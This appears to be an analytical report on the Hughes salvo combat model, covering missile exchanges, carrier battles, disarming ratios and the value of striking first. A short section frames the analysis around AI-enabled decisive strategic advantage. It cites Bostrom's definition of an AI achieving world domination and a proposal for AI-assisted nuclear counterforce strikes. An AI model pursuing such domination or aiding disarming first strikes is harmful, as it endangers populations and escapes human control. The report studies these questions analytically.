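# Salvo combat models and the advantage of detecting and striking first

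## What a salvo model describes

A salvo model is a small set of equations for combat in which each side launches a salvo, a group of missiles or aircraft that arrives all at once, and the enemy tries to shoot them down before they strike. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who later taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, built the best-known version to study missile battles between warships. Analysts have since applied it to the carrier battles of the Second World War and, in modified form, to Israel's Iron Dome missile defences.

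For each side, the model takes the number of ships, the missiles each ship fires, the missiles each can stop and the hits each can take. From these it calculates the losses on both sides. Its best-known result is that when a single salvo can do great damage, the side that finds the enemy and fires first may win with few losses, sometimes against a larger fleet. Hughes reached this result through an older theory of gun combat, in which firing first matters much less.

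### Gunfire and the advantage of numbers

Two lines of battleships shelling each other wear each other down. Naval officers of the early twentieth century estimated that big guns would need about twenty minutes of unopposed fire to disable a modern battleship, and a ship under fire normally shot back during that time. Each ship lost also reduced its side's fire, so early losses led to further losses.

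*The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992) traces the mathematics of this process to J. V. Chase, a lieutenant on the staff of the US Naval War College. In 1902 Chase's colleagues were arguing about the value of concentrating fire, mostly in what he later called "glittering generalities", and he wanted something more tangible. He assumed that every ship could fire at every enemy ship and that gunners shifted to a new target once the old one stopped fighting. A fleet's strength then grows with the square of its numbers, because each extra ship adds fire and gives the enemy another target. A fleet with half as many ships can match the larger one only if each of its ships has twice the firepower and can survive twice the damage.

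Chase illustrates this with two evenly matched fleets of eight identical ships, in which one ship on one side is masked for a time and cannot fire. The other fleet destroys the seven ships that can fire and still has the equivalent of nearly four intact ships. It then destroys the eighth and finishes with the equivalent of 3.74.

The Navy classified Chase's paper and did not release it until 1972, so other people had to find the result again. Commander Bradley Fiske did so in a prize essay of 1905. The Englishman F. W. Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov followed about a decade later, and the theory now usually goes under Lanchester's name. Fiske used tables in place of calculus. He gave one force a fighting power of 1,000 and the other 500, and let each side's fire in every round destroy an amount equal to 10 per cent of its own remaining strength:

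| Salvoes fired by each side | Larger force | Smaller force |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 950 | 400 |
| 2 | 910 | 305 |
| 3 | 879 | 214 |
| 4 | 858 | 126 |
| 5 | 845 | 40 |
| 6 | 841 | 0 |

The larger force starts with a two-to-one advantage, which grows to more than four to one after three salvoes and about twenty-one to one after five. It destroys all 500 of the smaller force and keeps 841 of its own 1,000, or 866 if both sides fire continuously. Surprise makes little difference. If the smaller force gets a free opening salvo under Fiske's rule, it still loses, and about 784 of the larger force survive. One round of gunfire does too little damage to reverse the odds, and the larger force has plenty of time to fire back.

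Chase wrote that sudden destruction would upset his calculation, though least if it came near the end of the fight. He concluded that the side with weaker gunfire should use the ram or the torpedo as early as it could. He took this no further, but it is an early form of the idea behind the salvo model. A weapon that does its damage all at once helps the weaker side most when it is used before steady fire has done much damage.

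### One large pulse

Aircraft carriers brought that kind of weapon to the centre of naval war. A carrier's air wing could reach an enemy 200 nautical miles away and deliver its bombs and torpedoes within minutes. The last edition of Hughes's textbook on naval tactics, written with Robert Girrier and quoted at length in Isegoria's blog post *The phenomenal shift in tactics during World War II* (2026), treats the air wing as one large pulse of firepower released on arrival over the target. The battles of 1942 fitted quite well a simple rule that one air wing, if it found the enemy, put one enemy carrier out of action.

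Hughes illustrates this rule with three carriers against two. Under the gunfire theory, the fleet of three would destroy the fleet of two and lose the equivalent of about three quarters of one carrier. If instead both fleets launch their air wings at the same moment, the fleet of three still destroys its enemy but loses two carriers, because the smaller fleet has already launched all its aircraft. If the fleet of three strikes first, it loses nothing. If the fleet of two strikes first, it leaves its enemy with one carrier against two, and its enemy can no longer win.

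The real battles were about as destructive as the rule implies. Twenty-three carriers fought in the four big carrier battles of 1942, and thirteen went out of action. By November each side had one operational carrier left. Finding the enemy became as important as shooting at him. Lieutenant Brian Galvin, writing in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings* in 1991, gives Midway as the obvious example, where the inferior American force found and engaged the enemy first. He argues that battleships could not have won it because they would have had to close to gun range, losing surprise and coming under the stronger fleet's fire.

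Japan had the most to gain from striking first and relied on it most heavily. According to Isegoria's extracts, Japan could not sustain one-for-one carrier losses against the United States, so its commanders had to attack effectively first and accept the risks of stealth, deception and divided forces. They gambled that one carrier could sink two. The extracts describe this as a good gamble at the beginning of 1942 and a very bad one by the end.

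Defence spoiled the gamble, as the US Navy put more fighters on its carriers and more anti-aircraft guns around them. Radar gave early warning of raids, and codebreaking left the Japanese almost no chance of surprise. By 1944 the rule that one air wing could sink one carrier had begun to fail, and the Americans, who also had twice as many carriers, no longer needed to attack first. The evidence is thin, because only one carrier battle took place that year, off the Marianas in June. But it persuaded Hughes that any later model had to subtract what the defender stopped from the attacker's strike before calculating the damage.

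*A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* (Armstrong, 2005), which adds chance to Hughes's equations, cites the Exocet missiles that struck British warships in the Falklands in 1982 as the kind of weapon that the gunfire equations no longer fitted. Ships fire shells in large numbers, and each shell has a small chance of hitting and is very hard to shoot down. They fire far fewer missiles, but each one will probably hit unless the defender stops it, which is often possible. A missile-armed ship may also carry enough missiles to disable several similar ships with one salvo, whereas a carrier's air wing in 1942 disabled about one carrier on average. According to Isegoria's *The evolution of firepower warrants deep reflection*, which draws on the same textbook, a side with only half the enemy's numbers can then win if better scouting and command let it attack effectively first.

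### Hughes's model

Hughes presented the missile model in 1986, in the tenth chapter of *Fleet Tactics*, a textbook for naval officers that went through two more editions. His students at the Naval Postgraduate School tested and extended the model, and the 1992 report gathered their work. *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995) is the journal version that most later researchers cite. Wills (2022), a naval analyst, calls the equations a standard method of understanding cruise missile combat.

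Hughes was concerned with ship design as much as tactics, and asked whether the US Navy was putting too many weapons into ships that could not survive a hit. He called a contest stable when the side with the greater combat potential keeps winning, and found that contests become unstable as the power of a salvo outgrows the fleets' ability to survive one. Weak ships are the likely cause of this instability. Having more ships remains the most dependable advantage, as it was for Chase. If each ship on one side is twice as good as an enemy ship in attack, defence and toughness, the enemy can still match that side by bringing twice as many ships.

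Hughes did not offer the model as a way to predict battles. One of his students, Thomas Beall, tried simple equations of this family on fourteen battles of the two world wars and found them a fair representation of what had happened, but only after he had put in which ships fought, when they opened fire, what they aimed at and how often they hit. Nobody has those facts before a battle, and Hughes concluded that no model, however detailed, could have predicted the results without them. He also found that the outcome of missile combat depends heavily on the particular inputs, with no clear pattern from case to case. Galvin adds that the basic equations treat all the ships on a side as identical and ignore the range of their weapons, and that the hardest part is agreeing on the values to put in.

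In his model, Hughes counts ships out of action, meaning unable to fight for the rest of the engagement, whether or not they sink. Sinking a ship takes roughly two to four times as much ordnance as putting it out of action, and a commander who has disabled every enemy ship can sink them afterwards without risk. Hughes regards ships sunk as a measure of strategic success, since a navy can repair a damaged ship and send it back. So a salvo that wins the battle in the model may still leave the enemy able to repair much of his fleet and fight again.

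### The terms

Blue and Red are the two sides, and Blue is the one that may strike first. Each has a number of units, usually ships but sometimes aircraft or missile launchers.

A unit's striking power is the number of accurate missiles it fires in one salvo, meaning missiles that will hit unless the target defends against them. Its defensive power is the number of incoming missiles it can stop in a salvo, and its staying power is the number of hits needed to put it out of action. Hughes assumes that a defence stops every missile up to its limit and none beyond it. If a Blue destroyer with a striking power of six fires at a Red frigate with a defensive power of four and a staying power of two, the frigate stops four missiles and the other two put it out of action. If the destroyer had fired only four, it would have done no damage.

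Two more terms account for what each side knows. Scouting effectiveness, from 0 to 1, is the share of its striking power a side can use, given what it knows about the enemy's position and make-up. At 0, the side has no target to shoot at. Readiness, also from 0 to 1, is the share of its defensive power a side has working when the salvo arrives. It may be very low if the crew does not expect an attack.

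An effective first strike lands before the enemy fires and does enough damage to make the reply weak or impossible. The disarming ratio is the smallest ratio of Blue to Red units at which Blue's first strike leaves Red unable to reply. When both sides fire, Hughes prefers the fractional exchange ratio, which is the share of Red lost divided by the share of Blue lost. If Red loses half its ships and Blue a quarter, the ratio is 2. A ratio above 1 means that Blue would still have ships fighting when Red had none.

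### First strikes and a lead in AI

These ideas are also used well outside naval tactics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable an AI to achieve complete world domination. Other writers apply the term to a state whose lead in AI is large enough to let it dominate all rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on a site for the effective altruism movement, adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the holder might also have to be safe from every existing or future attack.

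One proposed way to gain such a lead is a first strike that succeeds through better sensing and speed. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale describes how a state could use AI-assisted research to find its rivals' nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, destroy them all at once and so escape serious retaliation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes such a strike as nearly impossible, because an attacker does not know where all the weapons are and cannot hit them fast and precisely enough. Both claims concern scouting and striking power, so a salvo model can help to test them.

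This report starts with the arithmetic of a single missile exchange, then covers the value of hitting first and how scouting, surprise and hiding largely determine which side does. Because the results mean little without realistic inputs, it then estimates those inputs from real missile attacks, and examines the 2026 war with Iran to see whether a successful first strike also ends a war. The last sections build on this to translate a lead in AI into changes in the inputs, apply the arithmetic to nuclear forces, and work out when the advantage of going first would tempt either side to attack.

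## Calculating an exchange of missiles

Suppose that Blue and Red fire at the same moment, so that both salvoes are in the air before either one lands. Each of Blue's B ships fires β accurate missiles, which sends βB missiles towards Red. Red's A ships stop y missiles each, or yA in all. The remaining missiles hit, and every w hits put one Red ship out of action. The same steps with the sides reversed give Blue's losses:

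Red's losses = (βB − yA) / w

Blue's losses = (αA − zB) / x

Neither figure can fall below zero or exceed the number of ships on that side. The equations also assume that each side knows where the enemy is and that all its defences are working.

Armstrong (2013), in *The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire*, worked an example with identical ships that each fire 4 accurate missiles, stop 2 incoming missiles and survive until the third hit. If four of these ships fight four others, each side fires 16 missiles and stops 8. The other 8 hit, so each side loses 8/3, or 2.67, ships. The loss is fractional because Hughes assumes that hits fall evenly across a fleet and that a ship's fighting power drops in proportion to the hits it takes. Each ship therefore takes 2 hits and keeps a third of its power, and the four together have the fighting power of 1.33 undamaged ships.

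If Red has a fifth ship, it fires 20 missiles. Blue stops 8, and the other 12 put all four Blue ships out of action. Blue still fires 16, but Red now stops 10, and the 6 that hit put 2 Red ships out of action. The extra ship adds four missiles to Red's attack and two interceptions to its defence, and Red can take three more hits before losing all its ships.

The calculation has to subtract the interceptions before it limits losses to 100 per cent. *The Fundamentals of Salvo Warfare* (1990), by Jeffrey Cares, a student of Hughes, compares the equations with a rival formula by T. C. Taylor that uses percentages. In one case, eight missiles approach a ship that can stop four, and two hits would put it out of action. Four missiles get through, twice as many as the attacker needs. Taylor's formula starts with the damage the eight missiles would do to an undefended ship, limits it to 100 per cent,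 and then halves it because the defence stops half the missiles. The result is a ship that is still half effective when it should be out of action.

### Thresholds

In the four-against-four battle, losses rise from nothing to everything over a narrow range of striking power:

| Missiles per ship | Fired by each side | Stopped | Hits | Ships each side loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
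| 3 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

Going from four missiles per ship to five increases striking power by 25 per cent but raises the enemy's losses by half, from 2.67 ships to the whole fleet. A sixth missile per ship adds nothing, because the whole fleet is already lost. Defence has thresholds too. Against four missiles per ship, a side that stops three missiles per ship loses 1.33 ships instead of 2.67, and a side that stops four loses none.

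Between equal fleets of identical ships, a salvo does no damage until the missiles fired per ship exceed the interceptions per ship. It destroys the whole enemy fleet once the missiles per ship reach the interceptions plus the staying power, which is 2 + 3 = 5 for these ships. When the fleets differ in size, the larger one destroys the whole enemy fleet once it has 1.25 times as many ships, and takes no damage once it has twice as many. Against four ships, a fleet of five loses 2 ships, a fleet of six loses 1.33, a fleet of seven loses 0.67 and a fleet of eight loses none.

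Armstrong (2003), in *Effects of Lethality in Naval Combat Models*, sorts battles by these thresholds. He calls lethality between identical ships low if each fires no more missiles than it can stop, and high if each fires enough to overcome one enemy's defences and put it out of action. The ships in the example fall between the two, where adding ships steadily improves the result.

In a low-lethality battle, adding ships may change nothing. In an example from Armstrong, six Red ships face Blue ships that are half as good in every respect. Each Red ship fires 4 missiles, stops 8 and is put out of action by the fourth hit. A Blue force of five is eventually wiped out. With six ships Blue can stop every missile, but it needs 25 to get any of its own through. From 6 to 24 Blue ships, neither side can hurt the other, so sending 20 instead of 10 makes no difference.

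Real missiles and interceptors sometimes fail, so the thresholds are less sharp than the basic equations imply. Armstrong's version of the model includes chance. He considers two fleets of six ships, in which each ship fires 4 accurate missiles on average, stops 2 and is destroyed by the second hit. Under the basic equations both fleets are always destroyed, because each side scores exactly the 12 hits it needs. With chance included, both are destroyed only 29 per cent of the time. Each side has a 25 per cent chance of being the only one with ships left, and in the remaining 21 per cent of cases both have survivors.

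In another of his examples, with more heavily armed ships, adding a seventh ship to one of two equal fleets of six raises its probability of victory from zero to 100 per cent in the basic equations, but only from 19 to 67 per cent when the model includes chance. A claim that one more ship, or one more missile per ship, makes victory certain can therefore greatly overstate the advantage.

Armstrong later checked this version against simulations of 486 different battles and found it accurate, except where missiles tended to succeed or fail together. That could happen if, say, one decoy fooled a whole salvo.

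### Comparing losses

In the four-against-four battle, each side loses two thirds of its ships, so the fractional exchange ratio is 1. If Red has a fifth ship, Red loses 40 per cent of its ships and Blue loses all of its ships, and the ratio falls to 0.4.

Hughes intended the ratio mainly for comparing ship designs of equal cost when the enemy is unknown. Suppose Blue has four ships against four and can improve each of its ships in one way. The ratio rises from 1 to 1.33 if each ship survives one more hit, to 1.5 if it fires one more missile, and to 2 if it stops one more incoming missile, so the extra interceptor is the best choice at equal cost.

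The ranking changes with the enemy. If each Red ship fires 5 missiles and stops 3, Blue starts with a ratio of 0.33. An extra missile per Blue ship raises it to 0.67, an extra interception to 0.5 and an extra hit of staying power to 0.44. The extra missile doubles the damage because only one missile per Blue ship was getting past Red's defences. Hughes and his students kept meeting this kind of difficulty when they looked for the single best quality in a warship.

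The ratio is misleading when either side has overkill, scoring more hits than it needs to destroy the enemy. Suppose the original ships, four Blue and five Red, fire 8 missiles each. Blue scores 22 hits and needs 15 to destroy Red. Red scores 32 and needs 12 to destroy Blue. If losses are not limited to 100 per cent, the formula gives 147 per cent for Red and 267 per cent for Blue, a ratio of 0.55. This suggests a clear win for Red, although neither side has a ship left that can fight. With the limit, the ratio is 1, the same as in an even battle where both sides keep most of their ships.

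Hughes still thinks the surplus is worth knowing. The side that takes more surplus hits probably has more dead sailors and more sinking ships, and an attacker with hits to spare has a margin for bad luck. But a commander cannot use the surplus to predict who will control the sea afterwards. The ratio also fails when a defence can intercept more missiles than it faces, because the formula then gives a negative number of hits.

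Overkill and its defensive counterpart are common. Kesler, Lucas and Sanchez (2019), in *A Data Farming Analysis of a Simulation of Armstrong's Stochastic Salvo Model*, simulated 256 million battles with 5,120 combinations of inputs chosen to avoid very one-sided fights, and about 35 per cent of the combinations still fell into one or the other. Anyone who quotes an exchange ratio should therefore also give the number of survivors on each side.

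### Numbers against quality

By Hughes's rule, a fleet with half as many ships needs each of them to be twice as good in striking, defensive and staying power. Two Blue ships against four of the example's Red ships show why it takes all three:

| What each Blue ship has twice as much of | Red ships lost (of 4) | Blue ships lost (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Striking, defensive and staying power | 2.67 | 1.33 |
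| Striking and defensive power | 2.67 | 2 |
| Striking and staying power | 2.67 | 2 |
| Defensive and staying power | 0 | 1.33 |

Only the ships in the top row give an even battle, in which both sides lose two thirds of their force. Numbers have this advantage because doubling the number of ships doubles the missiles, interceptors and hulls, while a better missile launcher improves only the missile fire.

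In simulations by Kesler and colleagues, adding one missile per attacking ship raised the defender's average losses by 2.8 ships, while adding one attacking ship raised them by only 0.6. These increases are roughly in proportion to the number of missiles each change adds to the salvo. The simulated fleets had 9 to 18 ships with 2 to 4 missiles each, and in a fleet of 13, another missile per ship adds 13 missiles while another ship adds about 3. Adding one interceptor per defending ship reduced average losses, also by 2.8 ships. A formula with only ten terms accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in average losses, so losses are less chaotic than Hughes feared, at least across the range of ships that Kesler and colleagues tried.

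Having more ships matters less once salvos are powerful enough. If the two Blue ships in the table keep their original defences and staying power but fire 10 missiles each, they score the 12 hits they need to destroy all four Red ships. Blue still loses both of its own ships, but that may be enough if its aim was to keep Red out of the area.

Armstrong shows how far this could go over a whole campaign. Red has 21 ships and Blue has 19, and each Red ship is worth about 1.3 of Blue's. Blue arranges three battles in which six of its ships meet seven of Red's. Blue is weaker in each battle, but both forces are wiped out every time. Red ends with no ships, and Blue has the one it held in reserve. In each battle Blue scores exactly the 28 hits it needs, so one more miss would leave Red with a damaged ship.

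### Instability

The thresholds also explain the instability that worried Hughes. In an equal battle, losses rise from none to total as striking power increases from the defensive power to the defensive power plus the staying power, a range as wide as the staying power. For the ships in the example, it runs from 2 missiles to 5, which is wide relative to their striking power of 4.

Suppose that much more heavily armed ships each fire 20 missiles, stop 18 and are destroyed by the second hit. When four of these ships fight four others, each side fires 80 missiles and stops 72, so 8 missiles hit each side and destroy all four of its ships. If one side can stop 20 missiles per ship, an 11 per cent improvement, it still destroys the enemy but loses no ships.

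A fifth ship does the same. The five ships stop all 80 missiles fired at them and score 28 hits in return, more than three times as many as they need. With the original ships, the five-ship side lost 2 ships.

If it took twenty hits to put each of the heavily armed ships out of action, each side would lose only 0.4 of a ship in the four-against-four battle, and adding a fifth ship to one side would raise the other's losses to only 1.4 ships. Hughes therefore recommends tougher ships or more of them. He also concludes that when both sides have very powerful salvoes and fragile ships, each has a strong reason to strike in a way that prevents the other from firing back.

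The gap between missiles fired and missiles stopped therefore matters more to a forecast than either figure alone. When both figures are large and nearly equal, a small error in one can reverse the result. In the example above, an analyst who is 10 per cent wrong about interceptors will predict the wrong winner, or predict a winner when neither side wins.

### What the equations assume

Cares reduced the model to three laws. The first is that a salvo exchange is a series of separate pulses, unlike the steady attrition of a gun battle. An analyst can therefore calculate each salvo on its own, including one that gets no reply. The second is that the defender's actions subtract from the attacker's pulse, and damage depends on what remains divided by the target's staying power. The third sets the units, with missiles that get through measured in hits, staying power in hits per ship, and damage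 in ships.

The basic equations add stricter assumptions, and Cares tested them in 275 simulated battles between frigates, using a wargame that the US Navy employed to train officers. Every frigate fired four missiles and defended only itself, and two hits always put one out of action. Cares worked out an average striking power of 2.44 hits and a defensive power of 1.40 interceptions per frigate. He then compared the equations with the simulated losses:

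| Battle | Side | Losses from the equations | Losses in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frigate surprises one | The surprised frigate | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| One frigate surprises two | The surprised pair | 1.22 | 1.24 |
| One against one | Each side | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| One against two | The pair | 0 | 0.54 |
| One against three | The three | 0 | 0.30 |
| Two against three | The pair | 2.00 | 1.61 |
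| Two against three | The three | 0.34 | 0.97 |

The equations did well when the defenders were caught by surprise and fired no interceptors. The errors came with the defence.

The equations assume that no missile gets through until the defence reaches its limit. If some get through earlier, ships go out of action in battles where the equations predict no losses, as happened to the pair and the three frigates that faced a single attacker. Some defenders fired at the same missile, and others shot down missiles that would have missed anyway. A prediction of no losses is therefore the least reliable result, and defenders should expect some damage even then.

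Cares's predictions came much closer to the simulated losses when he measured striking and defensive power separately in each kind of battle. This was a weak test, because he calculated the attacker's striking power by adding the missiles that hit to those the defence shot down, and the equation then subtracted the ones shot down.

In the equations, the missiles are also spread evenly over the targets. In a battle, some ships may by chance take more than their share, and the hits then do less damage than the equations predict. When two frigates fought three, the pair took 4.48 hits on average, more than the four needed to destroy both, but lost only 1.61 ships. In one battle five missiles hit and put only one frigate out of action. Cares attributed the whole shortfall of about 20 per cent to this bunching. Variation in the number of hits also contributed, since his records show that in nine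 of the 25 battles fewer than four missiles hit, too few to destroy both frigates however they landed.

An attacker may also concentrate fire on purpose, which does more damage than the equations give. Armstrong (2006), in *Effective Attacks in the Salvo Combat Model*, considers ships too far apart to defend one another. Each ship stops three missiles and is put out of action by the third hit. Six missiles aimed at one ship put it out of action, while three aimed at each of two ships do no damage. With nine missiles, concentrating fire and dividing it do equal damage, and with more than nine, firing at both ships is more effective.

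The same tactic could change a result in the original example. Against eight Red ships, four Blue ships fire 16 missiles and Red stops all of them, so the equations give no damage. If the Red ships can defend only themselves, Blue can aim five missiles at each of three ships and put all three out of action. It is therefore worth checking whether ships can protect their neighbours before multiplying one ship's interceptions by the size of the fleet.

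The equations also assume that each side has the range to reach the other. If Blue's missiles fly further and Blue can track Red's ships at that distance, only the equation for Red's losses applies. Hughes calls a ship with this advantage unassailable, as long as it can do its job without coming closer. A battle in which one side never fires, whatever its striking power on paper, is a sign that the assumption has failed. The equations don't account for ammunition running out. In a low-lethality stand-off neither side loses a ship, but Armstrong expects something outside the model to end it, such as one side using up its missiles.

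An analyst can often correct for these failures with better inputs. A more basic problem arises when a salvo affects the battle without hitting anything. Hughes gives the example of Jutland in 1916, the largest battleship action of the First World War. At the climax of the battle the German fleet was in serious trouble, and its commander, Admiral Scheer, ordered his torpedo boats to attack the British line. None of the torpedoes hit, but the British commander saw their wakes and turned his battleships away, and the German battleships escaped. Some historians regard the attack as decisive. The equations give it a value of zero because they count only damage to ships, and Hughes accepts that the model is deficient whenever something else decides a battle.

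## Calculating what it is worth to strike first

In the battles so far, both salvoes were in the air before either one landed. Suppose instead that Blue's salvo lands before Red has fired. Red defends itself and takes its losses, and only the surviving ships can reply. Armstrong gives examples of how navies have managed this: surprise at Pearl Harbor in 1941, better scouting at Midway in 1942, tactical positioning in the Philippine Sea in 1944, and longer-ranged weapons at Latakia, a missile battle off Syria in 1973. The arithmetic is the same in each case, and it takes two steps:

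Red's survivors = A − (βB − yA) / w

Blue's losses = (α × Red's survivors − zB) / x

The usual limits on losses apply. Blue's salvo counts as a first strike only if it lands before Red fires. If Red detects the missiles in flight and fires back before they land, the two salvoes cross and the simultaneous equations apply again.

Armstrong's example uses the same ships as before, four for Blue and five for Red. Each ship fires 4 accurate missiles, stops 2 and is put out of action by three hits. Blue fires first, and its salvo again puts 2 Red ships out of action. The other three Red ships then fire 12 missiles, of which Blue stops 8, and the remaining 4 put 1.33 Blue ships out of action. When the two sides fired together, Blue lost all four ships.

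Red loses 2 ships either way, because firing first does nothing to strengthen Blue's salvo. The whole gain comes from the 8 missiles that Red's two disabled ships never fire. In the simultaneous battle 12 missiles hit Blue, so the first strike prevents two thirds of the damage. The general formula for this share is:

Share of Blue's losses prevented = α(βB − yA) / w(αA − zB)

The share rises with Blue's numbers, striking power and defensive power. It falls as Red becomes more numerous, better armed, better defended or tougher. A weak side therefore gains less from striking first than a strong one, unless the strong side is so strong that it would suffer no losses anyway.

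These equations cover one strike and one reply, and the rest of the battle depends on who fires next. After the reply, Blue has 2.67 ships and Red has 3. If Blue also lands its later salvoes first, its third salvo destroys the last of Red's fleet, and Blue keeps 2.5 of its original four ships. If the two sides fire together from the second round on, Red destroys Blue's fleet and has 1.44 ships left. So anyone who claims that a side would win by striking first should say whether it would keep the initiative after its first salvo.

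### How many ships the first shot is worth

Armstrong also expresses the advantage in ships. He calculates the ratio of Blue to Red ships at which both sides lose the same share of their fleets, which he calls the parity point. When identical ships fire simultaneously, parity occurs at equal numbers. When Blue fires first, he finds parity at 0.573 Blue ships for each Red ship, so one ship firing first is worth 1.74 ships firing second.

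The published figure is too high, because his own equations give a lower one. If Blue has r ships for each Red ship, Red loses (4r − 2)/3 of its fleet and Blue loses (20 − 22r)/(9r) of its own. These losses are equal when 3r² + 4r − 5 = 0, which gives r = 0.786. One ship firing first is therefore worth 1/0.786 = 1.27 ships firing second.

A quick check confirms this. If 1.74 were right, four Blue ships firing first would be an even match for seven Red ones. Blue fires 16 missiles, Red stops 14, and Red loses two thirds of a ship to the 2 that hit, which is less than 10 per cent of its fleet. The remaining Red ships reply with about 25 missiles, Blue stops 8, and the other 17 are more than enough to destroy all four Blue ships. The figure of 0.573 results from adding Red's interceptions to Blue's missiles, instead of subtracting them, when calculating Red's losses, so the cause is probably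 a sign error.

An advantage of 1.27 to 1 is still large, and parity is only one way to measure it. For the same ships, the two orders of fire compare like this:

| Result | Blue ships needed per Red ship if both fire together | Blue ships needed per Red ship if Blue fires first |
|---|---|---|
| Blue keeps some of its fleet | more than 0.80 | more than 0.65 |
| Both sides lose the same share | 1.00 | 0.79 |
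| Blue loses nothing | 2.00 | 0.91 |
| Red loses everything | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Firing first makes the biggest difference to how many ships Blue needs to escape unharmed. It needs twice as many as Red if both sides fire together, but can have slightly fewer than Red if it fires first. For example, ten Blue ships that fire first on eleven Red ones can put six out of action and stop all 20 missiles the other five fire back.

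### The disarming ratio

Blue's first strike leaves Red nothing to reply with when it scores enough hits to put every Red ship out of action. That requires βB − yA to be at least wA, which rearranges to:

B/A ≥ (w + y) / β

For the ships in the example, the disarming ratio is (3 + 2)/4 = 1.25. Blue needs five ships to disarm four, and seven to disarm five, since 6.25 must be rounded up. Red's striking power and Blue's defences do not affect the ratio, because Red never fires back. The formula assumes that Blue can target every Red ship and that all of Red's defences are working. The next section relaxes both assumptions.

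A disarming ratio below 1 means that a smaller fleet can disarm a larger one. This happens when each attacking ship fires more missiles than it takes to disable one enemy ship, including the missiles that ship stops. In the previous section, two Blue ships with 10 missiles each destroyed four Red ships but were destroyed in return. Their disarming ratio is 5/10, or 0.5, so if they had fired first they would have done the same damage and lost nothing. For the heavily armed ships that fire 20 missiles, stop 18 and are disabled by two hits, the ratio is 1. It rises to 1.1 if each Red ship can stop 20 missiles, or to 1.9 if each still stops 18 but takes 20 hits to disable.

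Blue often does not need to disarm Red completely. It escapes unharmed as long as Red's survivors fire no more missiles than Blue can stop, which requires:

B/A ≥ α(w + y) / (αβ + wz)

This is the 0.91 in the table. If Blue has no defences, z is zero and the formula reduces to the disarming ratio. It also approaches that ratio as Red's striking power becomes very large. The disarming ratio is therefore the right test when the attacker cannot stop the reply or cannot tolerate even a small one, as with nuclear weapons. A fleet with good defences can attack with a smaller force than this ratio requires.

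The damage from a single salvo also varies widely. Kesler and colleagues simulated battles in which both sides fired together, but a salvo fired first would do the same damage. When the attacker had two missiles per ship and the defender had two interceptors per ship, the defender lost 1.4 ships on average. When the attacker had at least 13 ships with four missiles each, and at least 73 per cent of those missiles were accurate, the average loss was 11. The defending fleets had 9 to 18 ships, so a first salvo did little harm in the first group of battles and was close to decisive in the second.

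### When the order makes no difference

In the basic equations, firing first is never worse than firing simultaneously, which is never worse than firing second. Armstrong also identifies the cases in which the order has no effect.

Striking first makes no difference when at least one side cannot get a missile through the other's defenses. If Red has eight ships in the example, it stops all 16 of Blue's missiles and fires 32, far more than it needs to destroy Blue's four ships. Red therefore wins without losing a ship, whoever fires first. Striking first never matters in the low-lethality battles described earlier, because at least one side in them cannot hurt the other.

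The order of firing also matters less when one side can destroy the other even after being hit first. With seven ships, Red loses two thirds of a ship and destroys Blue's whole fleet, whether Blue fires first or both fire together. Red would still prefer to fire first to avoid that loss. Blue cares about the order only because it would do no damage if Red fired first.

For the ships in the example, firing first reduces Blue's losses only if Blue has between about 0.65 and 2 ships for each Red ship. Below that range, Blue loses all its ships even if it fires first, and above it, Red cannot damage Blue's ships. Anyone who claims that striking first would decide a battle should show that the two forces are close enough in strength for the order to matter.

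### Carriers without defences

Hughes's rule for the carrier battles of 1942 is that one air wing disables one carrier, which leaves defence out of the calculation. In the notation used here, β and w are both 1 and y is 0, so the disarming ratio is 1. Under this rule, a fleet that strikes first disables every carrier in an enemy fleet of equal or smaller size.

In Hughes's example of three carriers against two, the larger fleet ends up with three carriers against none if it strikes first, and with one against two if its enemy does. Striking first therefore improves its margin over the enemy by four carriers in a battle involving five.

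The larger fleet cannot recover once the smaller fleet has struck first. If its last carrier strikes back, it disables one of the two enemy carriers, and the second enemy carrier then disables it. If both sides launch together, the larger fleet loses its last carrier and the smaller fleet still has one.

Under this rule, one carrier that strikes first is worth 1.62 carriers that strike second. The same parity test gives 1.27 for the missile ships, which gain less because of their defences. If they could stop no incoming missiles, one ship firing first would be worth 1.87 ships firing second. Stronger American defences by 1944 would therefore have lowered the value of a Japanese first strike as well as the damage it did.

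### Adding chance

The calculations so far use average performance for every ship. In Armstrong's version with chance, each missile has a probability of being accurate and each attempted interception has a probability of success. The damage from each hit also varies around an average. A ship that fires 8 missiles, each with an even chance of being accurate, has an average striking power of 4, but a particular salvo may contain two accurate missiles or six.

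Chance matters most near the disarming ratio. In Armstrong's example of six ships against six from the previous section, the disarming ratio is (2 + 2)/4 = 1, so six ships that strike first should put all six enemy ships out of action. With chance included, they do so only 54 per cent of the time.

An attacker who looked only at the low average of 0.88 surviving ships would not know about the risk of a heavy reply. Some ships survive in 46 per cent of cases, and in those cases an average of 1.9 do. They would fire about 8 missiles at the attacking fleet, which can stop 12 on average, so the attacker would usually be safe. But about one time in twenty, 3.7 or more ships survive and reply with about 15 missiles.

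Under Armstrong's formulas, a first strike by seven ships against the same six disarms the enemy about 83 per cent of the time, a strike by eight about 95 per cent, and a strike by nine about 99 per cent. The disarming ratio is calculated from averages and gives roughly even odds of complete success, so an attacker who wants to be 95 per cent sure needs eight ships, a third more than the ratio requires.

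Armstrong shows that a side that expects to come out ahead should want as little variation in the outcome as possible, so it might fight in calm weather with proven weapons and familiar tactics. A side that expects to lose should want more variation, since an unusual result is its best hope. An attacker comfortably above the disarming ratio therefore benefits from limiting variation, while one below it has to rely on luck.

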